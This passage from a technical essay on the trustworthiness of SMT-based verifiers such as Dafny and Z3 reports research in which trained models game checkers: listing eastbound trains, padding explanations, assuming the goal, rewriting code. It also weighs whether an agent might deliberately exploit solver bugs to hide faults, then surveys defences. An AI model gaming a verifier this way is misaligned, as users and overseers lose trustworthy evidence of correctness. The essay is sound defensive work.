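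The verifier would still have to accept wrong code during training. At the invented rate, this would happen once on average in a run with 100,000 wrong submissions, and a single example is unlikely to make the model produce such code regularly. The risk would be much greater if the run contained many tasks that could trigger the same bug.

Models trained this way do find flaws in logic checkers, though these flaws are easier to exploit than verifier bugs. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models for a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tested only whether the rule labelled the given trains correctly. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Olmo 3 sometimes listed the eastbound trains instead of giving a rule, while the models tested without this kind of training never did.

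These shortcuts became more common as the tasks got harder, rising from 40 on the ten easiest levels to 458 on the ten hardest. They also increased with reasoning effort. GPT-5-mini used none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of the same model with different checkers. The copy trained with the weak checker learned the shortcut, while the copy whose checker renamed the trains before applying the rule did not. This supports the worry that a model under pressure will use whatever the checker accepts. However, the checker's flaw was closer to a weak specification than to a solver bug, because listing the trains did satisfy its test.

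*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied a task where the true reward can be computed exactly. The model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. One checker tested whether the cited reasons were sufficient but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant reasons, so its reward reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The amount of damage varied between repeated runs, but its direction was consistent. Random noise in the checker only weakened the training.

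Dafny and similar verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct programs. In Egashira and colleagues' main experiments, wrong rejections that followed a pattern only delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid them. So training a model with a verifier that rejects too much is fairly safe, apart from the verifier's rare wrong acceptances. The experiments can't show how much those acceptances matter, because none involved a bug in an SMT solver. Gupta and Joshi point out that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on maths.

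### Deliberate intent

To exploit a solver bug, an agent would have to know of one or find one, then write a program whose query triggers it. AI systems have found soundness bugs in Lean and Rocq when people asked them to, so models may well have the skill. There is much less evidence that a model would do this unprompted. In a December 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute described AI proofs that exploit quirks of Lean, from inconsistent variables to a possible soundness bug, as "rare so far". He wrote this before the 2026 cases.

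The attack would be harder in Dafny than in Lean in one respect, because an agent can't bypass Dafny's translation the way Lean code can bypass Lean's front end. But Dafny's solver, Z3, is a much larger target than Lean's kernel. Rute argued in May 2025, also in the Zulip Chat Archive, that soundness bugs are not inevitable if the code that has to be right is small and heavily inspected, but Z3 is far from small.

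Thomas expects people to catch cheating in Lean but worries about a small exploit hidden in a very large body of code, which models can now produce easily. A Dafny user normally has less to inspect than a Lean user because there is usually no proof. Exploiting a solver bug through Dafny may therefore take more skill but leave fewer traces.

A wrong program that passes the verifier by accident can harm the user as much as one designed to pass. The main difference is that an AI acting on purpose could choose which fault to hide, while an AI with a habit of writing code that triggers the verifier bug would produce faults wherever that pattern happened to appear.

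### Whether anyone would notice

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse mathematically how errors that the checker accepts grow during training. The model's average reward is the fraction of its answers that the checker accepts, which can rise while the fraction of correct answers falls. For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%, the reward goes up but correct answers fall from 45% to 42% of the total. In general, this happens when the proportion of accepted answers that are correct falls by a larger factor than acceptance rises.

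They also prove that nobody can detect this from the training record alone, even if the record includes every answer, every verdict and the model's parameters. The checker gives the same verdict whether an accepted answer is right or wrong, so the record looks the same in both cases. More data from the same checker doesn't help, but separate information about whether some accepted answers are correct does. The proof assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer. This is false for Dafny, but wrong rejections don't reveal which accepted programs are wrong.

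For software, ordinary tests can supply some of that information. A program that bears no relation to its specification will probably fail the first few tests, even if a solver bug caused the verifier to accept it. Wrongly accepted programs are most likely to pass the tests too if they fail only on unusual inputs, like the absolute-value method that is wrong only for x = -1. People use verifiers to rule out such errors.

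Breen and colleagues found that verification and runtime tests measure different aspects of generated code, so a team that stops testing once its code verifies loses a check that does not depend on the solver. If a verified program did fail a test, somebody would still have to suspect the solver, and they would have good reason to suspect the specification first.

### Easier ways to get a wrong program accepted

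The most common objection is that an agent doesn't need a solver bug to cheat. Ma and colleagues say the simplest way to cheat is to tell the verifier to assume the desired conclusion. Models asked only to add proof annotations also sometimes change the code. According to *DafnyPro* (2026), some earlier systems had the model rewrite the whole program, which let it alter the logic, for example by changing a variable's starting value. The systems' improvised checks missed some of these changes.

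Weak specifications give an agent even more opportunity to get unintended code verified, and it may not have to cheat to do so. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification weak if it allows two different outputs for the same valid input. The paper proves that a specification is weak by finding a second program that Dafny also accepts for the same specification, and an input on which the two programs give different results. Of 3,910 verified Dafny methods from two benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications.

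One of these methods calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A method that always returns 0 therefore passes, even though the original method returns 462 when the maximum step is 1 and the only rung is at height 463. The benchmark had labelled this specification strong. Across the two benchmarks, the existing labels were wrong for 16.3% of the methods.

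The 85% figure overstates the number of mistakes, because a specification can deliberately leave a choice open, such as by letting a search method return any matching position. The methods also come from benchmarks, but real verified systems have the same problem. Silva and colleagues recount that the specification of IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny, did not require each request to take effect exactly once. Researchers could therefore switch off the code that removes duplicate requests, and the program still verified. Another project, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug let an incorrect implementation pass.

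An agent that writes its own formal statements can introduce such errors without anyone noticing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a model that had to formalize a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise was always false and the wrong step became provable.

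Failures found in verified software also tend to be outside the proofs. The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, the verified compression library. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then asked it to look for bugs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the program more than 105 million times.

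It found no memory errors in the verified code. Its only findings were the bug in Lean's runtime and a way to crash lean-zip's unverified archive reader. The post compares this with an earlier study of the C compiler CompCert, in which a fuzzer found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimization passes.

This is good evidence that verification worked where the developers applied it, but it is less informative about false proofs. The fuzzers looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, many of which Lean's type system prevents even without a separate proof. A false theorem about the compressed output might not cause a crash or a memory error. Lean also checks proofs with a kernel, so the test did not depend on an SMT solver's unsat result.

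### After the easy routes are closed

Easier ways to cheat matter less if developers block them. Ma and colleagues' audit already penalizes assuming the goal or altering the specification, and stronger specifications would block more ways to cheat. If an agent then can't solve a task, exploiting a bug in the tools is one of the few remaining ways to earn the full reward.

The audit can't detect that last kind of failure. It checks the program's text, which would contain only an ordinary programming mistake, while the false answer comes from the solver.

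Closing the easy routes makes solver bugs a larger fraction of the remaining failures, but their number rises only if agents trigger them more often. The evidence on whether they would is mixed. In Helff and colleagues' experiment, the stricter checker kept the model from learning the shortcut. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which researchers trained a language-model judge to resist phrases that had fooled it, but a new search found phrases that still made it accept between 9% and 31% of wrong answers. This shows that blocking known tricks may not be enough. Language-model judges are probably much easier to fool than a solver, though, so it doesn't show that agents will turn to solver bugs.

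Developers also fix solver bugs once they know about them, and a habit that relied on a fixed bug would stop earning rewards. But a fix helps only users who install it, and Dafny has stayed on an old version of Z3. A training run may also use one solver version throughout to keep rewards comparable, so a fix released during the run would not affect training until the next run.

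## Ways to trust less of the verifier

Dafny's trusted base contains hundreds of thousands of lines of code, most of them in the solver, Z3. Nobody has proved Z3 correct, and its developers keep changing it. Most remedies therefore leave the large tool as it is and add a small program that checks each result, which is practical because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Each remedy covers only part of the path from source code to running program, so a check on the solver's answer won't catch a mistake in the translation.

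### A proof certificate, checked by hand

A proof certificate is a detailed proof that a solver prints along with its unsat answer. A separate checker accepts the answer only if every step of the proof is valid. If a bug makes the solver wrongly answer unsat, at least one step must be invalid, so a correct checker will reject the proof.

The absolute-value method gives a small example. If the verifier puts both branches into one formula and negates it, the solver can write the result as three clauses, which are lists of statements joined by "or":

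```
1.  not (x < 0)  or  y = -x
2.  x < 0        or  y = x
3.  y < 0
```

The first two clauses describe the method: y is -x if x is negative, and x otherwise. The third says that the postcondition fails. A certificate for unsat could continue like this:

```
4.  not (x < 0)  or  not (y = -x)  or  not (y < 0)    arithmetic
5.  x < 0        or  not (y = x)   or  not (y < 0)    arithmetic
6.  not (x < 0)                                       from 1, 3, 4
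7.  contradiction                                     from 2, 3, 5, 6
```

The checker first compares clauses 1 to 3 with the query, because a valid proof about some other formula would be worthless.

Step 4 is the claim that x < 0, y = -x and y < 0 cannot all be true. To confirm this, the checker adds the two inequalities and gets x + y < 0. But y = -x means x + y is 0, so the three together would imply 0 < 0. Step 5 is the claim that x >= 0, y = x and y < 0 cannot all be true, which holds because the last two imply x < 0.

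The checker can confirm step 6 by assuming the opposite, x < 0. Clause 1 then leaves only y = -x, and clause 3 gives y < 0. Every part of clause 4 is now false, so the assumption was wrong and step 6 holds. For step 7, x < 0 is false by step 6, so clause 2 leaves only y = x. Clause 3 again gives y < 0, which makes every part of clause 5 false, so no values satisfy the query and unsat is correct.

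Suppose a buggy solver returns unsat for the faulty method, which tests "x < -1", and prints a certificate of the same form with -1 in place of 0 in the test. Step 5 would then state that x >= -1, y = x and y < 0 cannot all be true. They are all true when x and y are both -1, so the checker rejects the certificate and the user gets an ordinary failed proof instead of a wrong unsat.

Certificates for real queries need more kinds of steps because they must also justify how the solver prepares the formula. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* explains that before a solver starts searching, it rewrites expressions, chooses instances of "for all" statements, and introduces new functions to stand for values that the formula says must exist. The code that rewrites expressions was among the places where OpFuzz exposed the most bugs, so a certificate that covered only the later reasoning would miss many errors.

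### How much the certificates cover

Several solvers can print proofs, including Z3, cvc5, veriT, SMTInterpol and OpenSMT, but none can be assumed to do so for every theory it supports. *Extending DRAT to SMT* (2024) reports that no proof format has become the standard. A checker for one solver's proofs therefore usually cannot check another's.

cvc5's main format has more than 662 rules, and each step of a proof applies one of them. cvc5's developers also provide a checker, Ethos, which reads the rules from a file and confirms that each step follows them. This removes cvc5's search code from the trusted base, but a false rule in the file would still let a false proof through.

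*Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a tool that removes the need to trust the rules. It sends a mathematical claim from Lean to cvc5, translates each step of the resulting proof into Lean, and has Lean's kernel check the whole proof. For 163 of the rules, the tool uses theorems that its developers had already proved in Lean. The user doesn't have to trust cvc5 or the translation of the claim into cvc5's language, because the kernel would reject a proof that resulted from a mistake in either.

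Lean-SMT supports about 200 of the rules, or 30%. That figure understates its usefulness, because the developers chose the rules that the most common Lean goals need, and the missing ones mostly concern particular theories. Most queries from program verifiers also use a narrow set of theories. But a single unsupported step can stop a proof from translating, so the share of rules supported is a poor guide to the share of proofs that translate.

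Isabelle can also replay proofs from SMT solvers, and its developers have been extending this to cvc5. In an October 2025 mailing-list exchange with Blanchette (*Architecture problem*, 2025), Hanna Lachnitt wrote that the new support would not be ready for the next release candidate, two weeks away. She explained that cvc5's proofs are far more detailed than veriT's and that Isabelle is slow to read them. More detail makes each proof step easier to check but gives the checker more steps to read.

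Since September 2022, Z3 has been able to print shorter proofs in a format based on reverse unit propagation, the method used for steps 6 and 7 above. The older format recorded every combination of two clauses, which can make a proof too long to store. The newer one lists the derived clauses and leaves the checker to work out why each follows. In the example, the log could leave out the notes "from 1, 3, 4" and "from 2, 3, 5, 6".

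*Verifying Z3 RUP Proofs with the Interactive Theorem Provers Coq/Rocq and Agda*, by Bryant, Lawrence and colleagues, describes a checker for these logs that they are developing for railway signalling. They have proved in Rocq that if the checker accepts a log for a purely propositional formula (one with only true-or-false variables), the formula has no solution. The checker also handles steps about integers, but they have not yet proved those rules correct.

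For the absolute-value query, the Rocq proof would therefore cover steps 6 and 7 but not steps 4 and 5. This gap is serious for a Dafny user because step 5 was false in the faulty version of the method, and a bug in a solver's arithmetic would typically produce the same kind of false step.

The checker also produces long proofs, because to prove a log correct it currently has to generate all the intermediate steps that Z3's format leaves out. Bryant and colleagues see a benefit in this for critical systems, because other programs can check those steps too, which would help if someone found an inconsistency in Rocq itself.

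The *Zero-Trust* project's checkers and Sundance, the small solver by Shah and colleagues, have each certified the answers to most of the real verifier queries they were tried on. Certificates are therefore already practical for many verifier queries, but a project that required one for every query would have to rework some of its code.

Certificates would be especially useful when training an AI agent. If the reward depended on a checked certificate, a program that triggered a wrong unsat result would earn nothing, so training would not reinforce it. Only accepted submissions would need checking, and on difficult tasks these are a small fraction of the total. The agent could still gain from an incorrect translation or a weak specification, because checking a certificate does not check whether the query itself is right.

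### Asking a second solver

A simpler safeguard is to send each query to two solvers and accept the program only if both return unsat. The usual solver portfolio instead runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first definite answer. This settles more queries, but it accepts a wrong program if the first answer is a wrong unsat.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of two solvers lets through one wrong program in 100,000. Accepting whichever answer comes first could raise the rate to almost two in 100,000. Requiring both solvers to agree would lower it to one in 10 billion if their errors were independent. But if one in 20 of the programs that fool the first solver also fools the second, the rate is one in 2 million, 5,000 times higher than with independent errors. The benefit of requiring agreement depends almost entirely on how often the solvers share errors, and nobody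 has measured this for wrong unsats on verifier queries.

Different solvers sometimes make the same error. Z3 and CVC4, for example, both wrongly returned sat for one of YinYang's formulas. Running two versions of one solver gives less protection, because they share much of their code. A newer version can still be an easy check on an older one, since it includes fixes for known bugs.

Requiring solvers to agree also reduces completeness. Z3 had already settled every query in the newer Verus set that Shah and colleagues used, but cvc5 returned unsat for only 95.3% of them. If cvc5's failures were spread at random, it would have only about a 38% chance of confirming all the queries for a program that needs 20. The failures probably cluster in difficult programs, so more than 38% of such programs would pass. The comparison is also unfair to cvc5, because the programmers had reworded their code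 until Z3 could prove it. A team that used both solvers from the start would probably see fewer disagreements.

If one solver returns unsat and a second returns sat with values that satisfy the formula, the first solver's answer is wrong. If the second solver instead times out or returns unknown, the user has learned almost nothing.

### Checking the translation

Neither a certificate nor a second solver helps if the verifier translates the program into the wrong formula. One way to guard against this is to prove the translator correct for every program. Another is to check each translation after the verifier makes it, much as a checker uses a certificate to check each answer from a solver.

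Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers took the second approach for Boogie in 2021. For each program that Boogie accepts, their modified version also produces a proof in Isabelle that the program meets its specification if the final formula is valid. The proof covers the three core steps of Boogie's translation. If a bug in these steps added the assumption that x is not -1 to the absolute-value method, the proof would fail, because it has to hold for every execution.

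In 2024, Parthasarathy, Dardinier and colleagues extended the idea to the translation from Viper to Boogie. Each run produces an Isabelle proof that if the Boogie program is correct, so is the Viper program it came from. In principle, a user could combine this proof with the one for Boogie and a certificate from the solver. They would then no longer have to trust the Viper-to-Boogie translation, the core of Boogie or the solver. They would still have to trust Isabelle, the formal definitions of the two languages, any language feature or processing step that the proofs don't cover, and the tools that translate Go, Rust or Python into Viper.

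Checking each run suits tools that change often. Developers can rewrite part of the translator without having to prove the whole translator correct again, although they may have to adapt the code that generates the proofs. But every run takes extra work, and when a proof is missing or fails, the user doesn't know whether the translation was wrong or the proof generator was too weak.

Neither project covers the translation from Dafny into Boogie. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan took the first approach for Dafny, building new tools and proving them correct in the proof assistant HOL4. The tools are a verification condition generator and a compiler for a subset of Dafny that includes loops, arrays and mutually recursive methods. The compiler outputs CakeML, a language that already has a verified compiler to machine code.

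For programs in this subset, a user no longer has to trust Dafny's verifier or its usual compiler. The user still has to trust HOL4, the hardware and the formal definition of what Dafny programs mean. Nobody can prove that this definition matches what Dafny's designers intended. Most Dafny projects also use features outside the subset.

A third option is to build the verifier inside a proof assistant, so that every verification condition becomes a theorem for the kernel to check. A slide deck from Lean (2026) lists three such tools: Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into Lean; Velvet, which resembles Dafny; and mvcgen, which comes with Lean. These tools remove both the SMT solver and the formula generator from the trusted base.

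Generating verification conditions inside proof assistants has been too slow. According to Lean, it "has not scaled so far". Adam Chlipala's group documented the problem in Rocq, and Lean has it too. Andres Erbsen of Google has reduced it to a minimal test problem. Dafny's developers chose SMT solvers because the solvers automate so much of the work, and a kernel-checked replacement has to match that convenience. AI agents may make the automation less important, since they can write the proofs it used to find.

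### Several kernels for one proof

Most of these remedies rely on the kernel of a proof assistant for the final check. A kernel is far smaller than an SMT solver, but Lean's still had several soundness bugs in 2026. De Moura recommends having different people write independent kernels, so that a false proof has to get past all of them.

The Collatz case only partly supported this argument, because an outdated version of nanoda also accepted the false proof, and the official kernel and nanoda later both accepted another false proof. The number of kernels therefore matters less than how independent and up to date they are.

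Lean's developers have since made rechecking easier and added a kernel with a proof of its own. Lean 4.35.0 includes a command that exports a finished project and checks it again with a stripped-down version of the official kernel (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The whole process runs in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. Users who run this command don't have to trust Lean's large front end or any code that a project runs while Lean is processing it.

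The release includes four more kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. A "paranoid" mode runs all of them, plus a build of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, which could otherwise cause a wrong answer without warning.

Con-leche is the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that set theory contains objects that make all the accepted theorems true. No objects make False true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz "disproof".

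The guarantee assumes that the set theory is consistent, which mathematicians generally accept. It is also partly circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof, but a bug in the kernel would matter only if it affected this particular proof. The proof covers con-leche's source code, but not the Lean compiler and runtime needed to run it.

Con-ron deals with the last of these. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The two kernels use different compilers and runtimes, which are unlikely to contain the same bug, so De Moura recommends checking a proof with both kernels.

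All this takes surprisingly little time. On Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Scaling to larger projects is harder. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, but another Lean project has more than 50 million, and de Moura says the current way of exporting proofs to other kernels does not work at that size.

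The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis gave the kernels a difficult test in November 2026. It consists of 175,187 modules, and the exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports these results as of 20 November:

| Kernel | Result | Time or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, module by module | Accepted | – |
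| Official kernel, full export | Still running | Uses a single thread |
| nanoda | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, development version | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, built for the proof's version of Lean | Accepted | Five modules needed a higher step limit |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined | One data type not supported |
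| lean4lean, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Could not run | Could not read the older core library |

Several independent kernels accepted the proof, which is strong evidence that it is valid. But three of the four extra kernels in the then-current release could not process it. Sutherland notes that those three did not reject the proof, because they never reached a result. Like proof certificates, the verified kernels are very reliable on what they support but don't yet support everything. The fastest check also needs about 50 gigabytes of memory.

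### Proofs about machine code

Every remedy so far, except the verified Dafny compiler, ends with a proof about source code, so a compiler bug can still break the guarantee. One way to remove the compiler from the trusted base is to prove properties of the machine code it produces, which used to take far too much work for most software.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with the company Theorem that did this for 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Each library already had fuzz tests, which feed it generated inputs and check for crashes. The researchers turned the expectation behind each test into a formal property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote proofs of these properties, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

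EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test entry points. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs. The work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A binary with 18,000 instructions needed around 600,000 lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

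Users of these proofs have to trust Rocq, the stated properties and a formal model of the computer, but not a compiler, a formula generator or an SMT solver. The model assumes a RISC-V processor, a fixed memory budget and certain behaviour from Linux. The guarantee doesn't cover programs with multiple threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware. It also doesn't ensure that a library computes the right result, since a program that exits normally with a wrong answer satisfies the property.

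*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most people use these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with the C library glibc loaded at run time. Those users run machine code that the proofs don't cover. The RISC-V proof still makes a memory error in the source code less likely, but anyone who builds the library for another processor has to trust the compiler again.

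Leip's own project, at the security companies Zellic and V12, works on x86 programs that include glibc. This is much harder. Before a simple C program reaches its main function, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as the smaller C library that Anthropic and Theorem used on RISC-V. The x86 version of one string-comparison routine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 and 4 on RISC-V.

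The project has published a Lean proof that covers runs of one such program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Among other conditions, the theorem assumes that the processor follows a specific model and that Linux never refuses a request for memory. It also does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up. Leip considers this the first published proof of its kind, so the method is still at an early stage for the machines most people use.

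Google DeepMind has proved deeper properties of a single program, libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verifies libsignal's ARM machine code, including forward secrecy, which means that stealing today's keys does not reveal earlier messages. AI agents generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust.

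Those 26,000 lines are about a twentieth of the size of Z3, and a bug in Z3 could not affect the result. But somebody has to read them, and they are far longer than a typical specification in DafnyBench. A proof about machine code therefore lets people trust a smaller amount of formal text instead of a large amount of software, and the benefit depends on how carefully they review that text.

SMT-based verifiers are useful even in this kind of work. OpenNET reports that Anthropic also had a Python interpreter written in Rust and verified with Verus, which relies on Z3. To test whether the specification matched the standard version of Python, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases. A proof could not have replaced this comparison, because the specification itself was in question.

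Verus programs are better candidates for machine-code proofs than most Dafny programs, because they are written in Rust, which compiles to native machine code that researchers can analyse directly. Dafny usually compiles to C# or another language that needs a large runtime system, and a proof about the running program would have to cover that system too.

### What Dafny and Verus users can do today

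The easiest precaution is to introduce a bug on purpose and check whether the verifier rejects the program. A user who replaces "x < 0" with "x < -1" in the absolute-value method should get an error. If the method still passes, either the specification is too weak or one of the tools is wrong. The *Zero-Trust* project ran a larger version of this test on its Rust code. An AI agent can produce such changes in bulk.

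Another quick test is to add a false assertion, such as "1 = 2", at the end of a method. The verifier should reject it, unless no execution can reach that point. If the verifier accepts it, the preconditions or background axioms may contradict each other, or the solver may have wrongly returned unsat. A rejection proves little, because the extra assertion changes the query and may hide the problem.

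Users can also save the verifier's queries and run cvc5 on them, as Shah and colleagues did for their comparison. It makes sense to start with the methods that an AI agent got through the verifier only after many failures, since false acceptances are concentrated there. Because cvc5 will fail to settle some valid queries, users can treat its agreement as extra evidence and investigate only when it returns sat.

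Ordinary tests of the compiled program check the compiler and the runtime as well as the proof. Dafny can compile the same program to several languages, and most of the miscompilations that fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz found affected only one or two of them. Running the tests on two compiled versions and comparing the results can therefore expose such a bug. Any of these checks will stay useful for longer if a team keeps it out of the agent's training reward, because training then doesn't reward the agent for passing it.

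Dafny and Verus do not yet use the stronger remedies by default. Neither has its solver produce a certificate, requires a second solver to agree, or proves its translation correct. Research tools do these things, but for different languages. The validated translations are for Viper and Boogie, while certificate coverage is best for Verus. The verified Dafny tools come closest to a complete chain from source code to machine code, but only for programs in the subset of Dafny they support.
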